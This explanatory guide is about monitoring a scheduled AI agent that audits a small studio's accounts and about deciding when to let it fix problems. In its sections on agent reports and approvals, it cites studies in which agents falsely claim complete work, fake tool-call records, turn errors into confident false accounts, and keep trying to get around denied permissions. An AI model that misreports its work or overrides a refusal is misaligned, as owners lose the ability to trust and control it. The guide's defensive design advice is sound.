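The "Evidence" line should include only what the program can verify. An entry under Priya's account doesn't prove that she connected the app, since an intruder may have used her login. The next step therefore starts with asking Priya whether she did, preferably by phone or in person, because someone who controls her mailbox could answer an email.

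When one run finds several changes, a single message that lists them all is easier to handle than a separate message for each. Microsoft adds matching events to an existing alert if they occur within one or 15 minutes, depending on the plan. It also lets customers cap the number of emails an alert can send in a day. Both settings reduce clutter, but an owner who opens only the first email may not learn that a second mailbox is forwarding too. The studio's program should put the number of changes in the first line and the most urgent change below it.

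## How can the owner trust an agent that stays silent?

On most mornings the studio's owner should receive no message, because nothing has changed. But she would also receive none if the timer had stopped, Google had cancelled the token, the task had paused, or the agent had overlooked a new forwarding rule, so she can't tell from silence alone which of these has happened.

A daily "all clear" message is the kind of report the owner wanted to avoid. Research on people who receive many alerts suggests that it might also lead her to overlook real alerts.

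### Why people stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many of them, or too many useless ones. Much of the research comes from medicine, where software warns clinicians about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. Clinicians can dismiss more than 90% of drug alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and this can become a habit that leads them to dismiss valid alerts too.

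*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter more than how long a reminder has been in use. The study compared clinicians without changing the alerts they received, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

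Computer security teams receive even more alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000–134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule worked correctly but the activity was innocent. The alerts still could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) interviewed 20 members of such teams, who commonly blamed benign triggers for most of their false alarms.

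The studio will never receive thousands of alerts, so these figures don't predict how its owner will behave. The finding on repeats is the most useful one for her, and it supports the seven-day rule for suppressing repeated alerts. Benign triggers will probably be her main nuisance. When Tom connects a booking tool, for example, the program correctly flags it as new. Better detection wouldn't prevent that alert, but adding the tool to the approved list beforehand would.

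### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the program checks forwarding, apps and public files for each of the five staff, and checks administrators, two-factor login, bills, the domain and backups once for the whole studio. That makes 20 checks a day, or 600 in a 30-day month. Suppose also that one of the 600 involves a real problem, and that the program catches 95% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

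That sounds like a good checker, but only about 7% of its alerts would be real:

```
real alerts   = 1 × 0.95   = 0.95
false alarms  = 599 × 0.02 = 11.98
share real    = 0.95 / (0.95 + 11.98) = 7.3%
```

Catching every real problem would raise the share only to about 8%. Reducing false alarms helps much more.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
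| 2% | 12 | 7% |
| 1% | 6 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 61% |

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the problem is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still names this constraint as a primary driver of alert fatigue.

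Axelsson believed, but did not test, that if most alarms were false, a security officer would soon learn to ignore them all, even when there were few enough to investigate. An owner who can dismiss each false alarm in a minute may tolerate twelve a month.

A studio may well have only one real problem a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the owner would then get about eight alerts a year. About 12% of them would be real, but eight is few enough for the owner to investigate them all.

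Axelsson also showed that when problems are rare, silence is almost always correct, however bad the detector is. A checker that never sent an alert would be right on 599 of the studio's 600 checks. A year without alerts is therefore very weak evidence that the agent works.

### How long a failure can last

If each daily run succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, at least one run fails in about one month out of four (1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%).

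One missed run does little harm, because the next one finds any change that lasts. But failures are often consecutive. For example, an expired token makes every run fail until somebody renews it. A 1% failure rate could therefore mean one missed day every few months or a three-week gap every six years.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on OpenClaw that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, while the system's automatic tests and health checks showed nothing wrong. One daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the timer. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that OpenClaw uses to control its heartbeat. After that, the model answered every user message with the code for "no reply", so OpenClaw sent nothing.

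The paper covers a single system, whose operator wrote it with help from Claude. It includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the silent failures that lasted longest may be missing.

An agent may be silent simply because it isn't checking the account. ChatGPT may pause an unattended task after a period of inactivity, and Tarre reports that deleting the chat linked to a task also pauses it. An owner tidying her chat list could therefore switch off the audit without realising. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw lets users restrict the heartbeat to active hours, so it may not be checking at night.

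### A signal from every completed run

A check-in signal is a message that the program sends to a separate monitoring service after every completed run. The service contacts the owner only if an expected signal doesn't arrive, so she still gets no message on a normal day.

1. The owner tells the monitoring service to expect one signal a day. If the check runs at five, she might allow until eight.
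2. The program sends the signal as its last step, after the message service has accepted any alert and the program has saved the new snapshot.
3. If the service has received nothing by eight, it sends her a text message.

The signal needs no account data, so the monitoring service receives only confirmation that a run has finished. The program should send the signal so that the model doesn't need web access.

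An agent can't reliably alert its owner that it has stopped running. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to record when it last checked each source and to contact its user after more than eight hours of silence. The second instruction helps if the agent is running but has had nothing to report, but an agent that has stopped can't follow it.

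*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard, warns that an agent can keep sending signals from one part of its program after its real work has stalled. It adds a counter that rises with each completed step, so the monitor can detect when progress stops. The studio gets much the same protection by sending the signal only at the end of each run. Checking for missing signals won't, however, detect an agent that an attacker controls and that reports a false state.

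The monitor's warning must not depend on whatever has failed. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting blocked one, another only wrote its warning to a log, and a restart program reported success without checking. If the studio's monitor sends its warnings to the owner's Google mailbox, she may not see them when she is locked out of Google, a problem that text messages avoid.

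The monitor can fail too, so the owner can test it by pausing the audit for a day and checking that the text message arrives. If her product can't send check-in signals, a cruder substitute is a weekly calendar reminder to look at the task. ChatGPT's Scheduled page shows when each task will next run, so a paused one should be easy to spot.

### "Could not check" is not "no change"

A run can finish without having checked anything. In Wu's longest case, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS blocked scheduled programs from using the disk. The same restriction made the tools Wu used to investigate return empty results, which the system recorded as normal instead of as denied access.

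The studio's program should therefore have three possible results: "no change", "change found" and "could not check". It should return "could not check" when a service refuses the token, returns an error, or sends a list that is incomplete or suspiciously short, such as an empty list the day after one with 40 apps.

These messages can also cause fatigue. If 1% of the 600 monthly checks fail, the owner gets six messages a month, mostly about faults that last a few minutes. The program could retry an hour later and report only a second failure. If failures are independent, this reduces six messages a month to 0.06, or fewer than one a year. An expired token makes the retry fail too, so the owner still hears about it.

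The message should give the cause so that the owner knows what to do, as in "Google refused the token; reconnect the app" rather than "Check failed". Wu's evening summary failed for two days because earlier jobs had used up a free allowance at an AI provider. The error was "502: Bad Gateway" because three programs in a row had each dropped part of the explanation.

A model can make an error harder to recognise. In another of Wu's cases, error messages got into the material for a daily summary. The model turned them into a confident account of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent that account to the user. The studio's program should keep errors away from the model and report "could not check" in fixed wording.

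### Misses that repeat

A check that runs properly can still miss the problem. Daily runs can make up for an unreliable model if its mistakes are independent. An agent with a 5% chance of missing a lasting change on each run would then miss it two days in a row only 0.25% of the time. But some mistakes recur for the same reason each time, so repeating the check may not catch them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer easy questions. Its 544 prompts are grouped in families of four similar prompts, each family starting from a question that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

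The studio's agent may do better than that on a short list of apps. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the prompts came from questions that were difficult for models. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. But the test used single questions, while an agent has to get several steps right in one run.

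Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an agent that graded the same 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart, in fresh sessions. No exam changed grade, but the two runs agreed more closely with each other than with a human grader. The studio's agent could similarly overlook the same forwarding filter every morning, and running it more often would not help.

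### Planting a harmless change

The best way to find a repeated miss is to create a change that the agent should report. This tests every step from the token to the owner's phone. The owner already did this once for forwarding, before she relied on the check, but any of those steps can stop working later.

| Check | Harmless change | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| New forwarding | Forward mail containing a made-up word to a second address she controls | The other four mailboxes |
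| New third-party apps | Connect a reputable app that asks only for her name and email address | A familiar app that gains permissions |
| Publicly shared files | Make an empty document public | Files on shared drives |
| New administrators | Give a spare account a limited administrator role for a day | Disabled two-factor login |
| Unusual bills | Set the alert limit below this month's bill | Slow growth |
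| Expiring domains | Set the warning period longer than the time left | A failed renewal payment |
| Failed backups | Add a made-up backup to the list the program expects | A backup that nobody can restore |

She should undo each change after the alert arrives, or after the deadline if it doesn't.

Planted changes can reveal checks that do nothing. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had passed every time for months because they were running empty code. He discovered this when he deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and no alarm followed. His checks had prevented none of the 15 failures he reviewed, though changes made afterwards would have stopped 13 of them from recurring. Planted changes can also miss problems, because the owner can plant only what she has thought of.

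The scheduled run itself should find the change, because it may have different access from an ordinary chat where the same test succeeds. *Channel Fracture* (2026) reports that scheduled jobs in the agent Hermes cannot use the memory that its other sessions rely on. A check that stored its snapshot in that memory would work when run by hand but fail silently when scheduled.

A few successful tests can't show that failures are rare, and neither can a clean month of trial runs. If the owner plants 12 changes in a year and the agent finds them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 22%, because an agent with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of finding all 12.

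### When the agent's own report is wrong

The owner could simply ask the agent whether it completed the check. Several 2026 studies suggest that she should not rely on the answer.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them sets of files to review and asking them to explain what their review had covered. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

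Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The tasks were designed to require tedious reading, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, although reviewing every app in a long list is also tedious.

Reports from real work are also unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports that programming agents gave their users. In 37.24% of them, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported, though an unsupported claim can still be true. In one case, an agent said it had fixed missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

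*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, classified 679 cases (10.3%) as agents misreporting what they had done. In robot-control tests in *CodeActionBench* (2026), the model Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two setups using Opus did so in 26.8% and 34.2%.

Independent evidence seems to help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents doing simulated customer-service tasks. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success 45–48% of the time. When they failed at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they claimed success only 3% of the time. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

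A second AI model is a less dependable check. Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had really succeeded. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mainly because confident closing messages misled them. But a newer detector from Yang, He and colleagues had an average score of 93% for telling faithful reports from unfaithful ones. It used GPT-6 Astra and compared each claim with the records of the agent's work. The two tests differ too much to show how far models have improved, but the second shows that a model can check reports well when it has good records.

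The studio therefore needs a run log stored where neither the model nor its tools can write. For each check, the program should record the time, the result, the number of items Google returned, the number it compared, and whether the message service accepted any alert. If the agent reports that it reviewed every app but the log shows 25 of 40, the owner should trust the log.

There is evidence that some agents tamper with records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an AI evaluator, into OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. The agents expected somebody to score them on those transcripts. A weekly audit gives an agent much less reason to fake records, but keeping the log out of its reach takes almost no effort.

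### Why owners stop checking

The longer the agent works well, the less likely the owner is to look at its log. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly. An alarm can detect these failures, but she asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working, since operators pay little attention to a system that has worked acceptably for a long time.

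Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people notice automation failures in a 1993 flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it well. The studio's owner has a business to run, so she is more like the volunteers who had other tasks.

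Checking an agent's reports takes effort even when the user notices a problem. In conversations where a user challenged a false or unsupported report, Yang, He and colleagues found that resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. They could not count the reports that users wrongly accepted, which are a better measure of over-reliance. Those users also had a report to question, whereas an owner who receives only alerts has none when the agent is silent.

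People can be good at finding faults when they look. In Wu's system, a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, for instance by noticing that a summary seemed thin or that yesterday's had never arrived. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week for this. He was unusually attentive, and his agent sent several messages a day, so the share caught may be much lower elsewhere.

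The studio's owner needs something to read, but not often enough to become tired of it. A monthly summary is a reasonable compromise. The program should build it from the run log and the latest snapshots, without using a model:

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs | 30 expected, 29 completed, 1 could not check (Google refused the token on 14 November) |
| Forwarding addresses | 1, the accountant's |
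| Connected apps | 11, all approved |
| Public files | 12, all in the portfolio folder |
| Alerts sent | 2, both resolved |
| Last planted change | Public file, 3 November; alert arrived the next morning |

The list of current settings is the most valuable part of the summary, because the owner can compare it with what she knows about her business. If the summary lists no public files and she knows the portfolio has 12, she has found a fault that would never have caused an alert.

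## When should the agent be allowed to fix what it finds?

When the studio's agent finds a client's draft open to the public at five on a Saturday morning, its alert may go unread until Monday. An agent that could remove public access itself would end the exposure in seconds. But it would need permission to change files, and it would sometimes block a client who needed one. The owner should weigh the faster response against these risks separately for each kind of fix.

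### From an alert to an action

There are five steps between reporting a problem and fixing it freely.

| Step | What the agent does about the public draft | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tells the owner that a file is public | Read-only |
| Draft | Also tells her exactly which change would close it | Read-only |
| Act after approval | Closes the file once she approves | Write, if possible only after she approves |
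| Act within fixed limits | Closes public files in the client folders, up to five a run, and tells her afterwards | Standing write access to those folders |
| Act freely | Chooses for itself what to change | Standing write access to the whole account |

Drafting a fix saves the owner from working it out herself, and an agent needs only read-only access if it sends her the draft as text in a message. Saving a draft email in Gmail is different because an ordinary app needs write access, and the narrowest scope for that, gmail.compose, also lets it send mail. If an agent is supposed to draft but not send, its maker's software has to block sending, since the Gmail scope allows both.

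### Which fixes are safe to hand over?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. It blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For a scheduled agent, the harm from delay matters too, because that person may be asleep when the agent asks for approval.

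| Fix | Can the owner undo it? | Harm if the fix is wrong | Cost of waiting | Sensible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove public sharing from a file | Yes, in a minute | A client can't open a draft | Strangers can keep reading it | Act within fixed limits |
| Run a failed backup again | Yes, by deleting the extra copy | A small storage charge | The studio has no recent copy | Act within fixed limits |
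| Disconnect an app | Mostly, but its user has to reconnect it | A booking tool stops working | The app keeps its access | Act after approval |
| Shut down a cloud server | Usually, but it may lose unsaved data | The website goes offline | The bill grows by the hour | Act after approval |
| Remove a forwarding rule | Yes, but it won't forward mail that arrived in between | The accountant misses invoices | An intruder keeps receiving mail | Draft |
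| Remove an administrator | Only if another administrator remains | The studio locks itself out | An intruder keeps control | Draft |
| Delete mail | Only until Gmail empties the trash | The studio loses records | Almost none | Alert |

The forwarding fix stays at the draft step because Google uses the same request to turn automatic forwarding on and off, so a program that could stop forwarding could also start it. The backup fix is safe only if the new backup doesn't overwrite an older one.

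Whether the owner can undo a fix also depends on the service, as the PocketOS deletion showed. She can undo a wrong fix only if she knows about it, so the agent should report every change it makes.

A simple calculation shows when acting at once is cheaper on average than waiting. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, h the hours until the owner would respond, L the loss per hour from a real problem, and W the cost of a wrong fix. The program should act at once if:

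```
p × L × h > (1 − p) × W
which is the same as  p > W / (W + L × h)
```

Suppose wrongly closing access to a file costs $50, and each hour of real exposure costs $20. If the owner won't respond for 48 hours, the agent should close access whenever the chance of a real problem is above 5%. If she would respond within an hour, the threshold rises to 71%. Now suppose wrongly removing an administrator costs $5,000, and each hour of delay in removing a real threat costs $200. The threshold is then 34% for a 48-hour wait and 96% for a one-hour wait.

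If only 7% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example with a 2% false-alarm rate, the program should close the file over an unattended weekend but not remove the administrator. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show how much depends on reaching the owner quickly. The formula also assumes that nobody causes false alarms on purpose, but an outsider who learned what makes the program remove an administrator could try to trigger a removal.

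### When waiting is the worse choice

Suppose an intruder signs in as Priya at two on Saturday morning, adds a forwarding filter and starts requesting password resets. By breakfast the intruder could control the domain registrar account, so waiting for the owner to wake up and approve a fix would be a mistake.

Removing the filter would achieve little, because an intruder who is still signed in can add another. Suspending Priya's account would be better because it locks everyone out. Google keeps a suspended account's mail and files, and an administrator can restore it. The account doesn't accept new mail while suspended, so Priya would lose a morning's email if the alarm were false. If there is an intruder, the owner can change the password and check the connected apps before restoring the account.

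However, Google's scope for suspending users also allows creating and deleting them and resetting their passwords, so a standing token with that scope would be more useful to a thief than almost any other key in the studio. A token can't do more than the account that authorized it, so the owner could authorize it from a separate account with a custom administrator role limited to suspending users, if her edition of Workspace offers one. That role can't suspend a super administrator, which the owner probably is, so a person would still have to deal with a takeover of her account. The program should suspend at most one account before it contacts her.

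A five-person studio may do better with an alert that rings the owner's phone at night and goes to a second person if she doesn't answer. Either of them could suspend the account from a phone, so the agent would need no write access. For runaway bills, the cloud host may already have a safeguard. AWS, for instance, can stop chosen servers when spending passes a limit, either automatically or after someone approves.

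### Write access for one fix

The audit's token can stay read-only if a separate repair program makes the changes. For a fix that needs approval, the repair program doesn't need a token until the owner approves. Closing a public file could work like this:

1. The audit program saves a request with the file's ID, its current sharing setting and the proposed one.
2. The owner reads the request, approves it, signs in to Google and picks the file. Google's drive.file scope then limits the repair program to files she has picked with it.
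3. The program obtains an access token but no refresh token, so its access ends within an hour.
4. It checks that the file's sharing still matches the request, and saves the old setting.
5. It makes the change, then reads the setting again to confirm that the change worked.
6. It logs the request, the approval and the result, and revokes its token.

For one file, this takes about as long as closing it by hand. It is more useful for a batch of files or for a fix whose settings are hard to find.

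A program that acts without approval needs standing access, so the owner has to limit it in other ways. She could give it a separate Google account that can edit only the client folders. That account could also change the files' contents, so she needs backups it can't reach.

| Limit | Setting for closing public files | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The program contains code only for removing public links | The repair program |
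| Few targets | The account can edit only the client folders | Google |
| A maximum per run | Five files, after which it stops and asks | The repair program |
| An undo window | It keeps the old settings for 30 days | The repair program |
| A log entry | The change appears under the separate account's name | Google |

The maximum also protects against a faulty check. If a bug makes every file look public, the program closes five and asks before closing more. A similar limit would have stopped OpenClaw after five of Summer Yue's emails. For a fix that costs money, the owner can use a payment card with a low limit. The card issuer enforces that limit, whereas the agent could exceed a budget written only in its instructions.

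The program can also give notice before it acts. For example, it could message the owner at five to say it will close the file at nine unless she presses "keep". This suits only fixes that she can easily reverse, because she may never see the message.

### What OpenAI's dots may do

OpenAI's dots follow different rules depending on who started the work. When they do background research unasked, which OpenAI calls "proactive research", they can only use the read-only tools described earlier and save private notes.

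Users can also write Custom Rules. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, these determine which actions a dot can take alone, which need approval and which it must not take. Search Engine Journal reports that the rules can't loosen the limits on proactive research.

A dot has more freedom in scheduled and assigned work. It can use its own browser and cloud computer during an assignment, and Custom Rules can make its permissions stricter or looser. Only the user can do some jobs, such as changing a password. A dot that noticed the public draft during proactive research could tell the owner, but closing public access to the file would fall under the rules for actions. The owner could let the dot close public access to files in client folders, require approval for other sharing changes, and block deletion.

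Purchases show why such rules need careful wording. The user approves every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature. But a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, as Tom's Guide points out, so a rule that mentions only Wallet would not cover those purchases.

In December 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", but would still check before important actions. It isn't always clear what an earlier permission covers. If the owner approved closing public access to one file in March, a dot might later apply that approval to the same file, the whole folder or every public file. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot that approval of one message doesn't cover future ones. The owner could add a similar rule for changes to sharing.

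In OpenAI's September tests, dots passed all 17 cases involving explicit changes in permission. They did worse when they had to infer each task's limits from business records and context. In that test, increasing the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten raised the share of runs with a moderate violation from 8.6% to 19.7%, though no run had a severe one. Moderate violations included carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. The owner should therefore repeat the limits in each scheduled task.

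Whether a dot asks for confirmation may also depend on the model. OpenAI says its software gives dots' "confirmation-policy instructions" high priority, which suggests that the policy works at least partly as a prompt. OpenAI's *o3 cua system card* reports that Operator, an earlier agent, asked for confirmation in 94% of test cases, up from 92% for the previous version. It asked in every financial transaction tested, but failing to ask in 6% of cases would matter if the action were deleting files.

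Slack uses stricter conditions for a related decision, whether to let someone install an app. According to its *Guide to automation rules for app approval*, a rule can approve a request, restrict it or send it to a person, depending on the scopes the app requests, where it comes from or how an administrator decided an earlier request. These rules apply only before installation, whereas Custom Rules cover a dot's actions.

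Exact conditions are easier to predict than a model's judgement, but an administrator can still choose the wrong one. In Slack, a rule can match apps that request "any of" the scopes on a list or "only" those scopes. If the list contains low-risk scopes, an "any of" approval rule could admit an app that also requests a high-risk scope, while an "only" rule would not. The studio's repair program should use exact conditions like these because the owner knows in advance which few fixes the program may make.

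### Do people read what they approve?

Studies suggest that we shouldn't expect people to read consent screens carefully. In a 2012 study of Android users, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. In a 2010 paper, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell described showing different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like a licence agreement.

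Agents add another difficulty because an action may not include the information someone needs to judge it, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). "Remove Tom as administrator" may look like routine tidying unless the request also says that Tom is the only other administrator.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval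 works.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

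The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases one at a time. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Automated review by an AI model blocked more overreach than the users' rules did. A third group used this kind of review, and dots also have it.

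These approvals weren't necessarily careless. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, like the early tester in an Engadget example who approved an invoice that his dot had prepared without being asked. The participants also had no real money or files at risk. Even so, the result suggests that setting every rule to "ask" may not protect an owner. The "never" setting is safer for a fix she would never want.

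Repeated approval is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that people may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. An agent that asks less often after repeated approvals may therefore be responding to its user's fatigue.

Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents' reliance on step-by-step approval creates a high risk that users will ignore warnings or grant too much access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act without prompts inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, cut prompts by 84%. A sandbox doesn't help much with a live account, where every change affects real files and people. Choosing "Always allow" also reduces prompts, but it widens the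 agent's access without further notice.

Some products instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. The studio could likewise put four public files in one request, as long as the owner can refuse each one separately. She will probably see only a few requests a month, so she has less reason than a programmer to approve them automatically.

### What an approval request should show

"Allow this action?" doesn't give the owner enough information to decide. A request to close the public draft could read like this:

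| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Action | Remove public link access from one file |
| Target | "Halden-Orr merger logo, draft 4.pdf", which belongs to Priya |
| Effect | People who have only the link lose access. The two people at the client's firm keep theirs. |
| Reason | The file is public and is not in the portfolio folder. |
| How to undo it | Press "restore" within 30 days, or turn link sharing back on in Drive. |
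| If you don't answer | The request expires in 24 hours and the file stays public. |

As with alerts, the notice on the owner's phone should leave out the file's name, and an ordinary program should fill in the request so that planted text can't make a harmful change look safe.

The program should apply only the values shown in the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. If a file's sharing settings change between the request and the approval, the program should ask again.

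The agent should also treat a refusal as final. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another route after a user denies permission. In about 15–17% of runs in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, kept trying to get around a warning that prohibited an action. Without a write token, the studio's agent has fewer routes to try.

Tom could occasionally add a wrong request, such as a proposal to close a file in the public portfolio, to test whether the owner reads them. If she approves it, she can restore the file in a minute, but she should not rely on her approval to stop a more serious mistake.

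After many correct proposals, she may want to let the program make that fix without asking. As with the planted changes, a perfect record doesn't rule out errors. After 30 correct proposals in a row, the real error rate could still be almost 10%. That may be acceptable for closing files, but not for disconnecting the apps her staff depend on.
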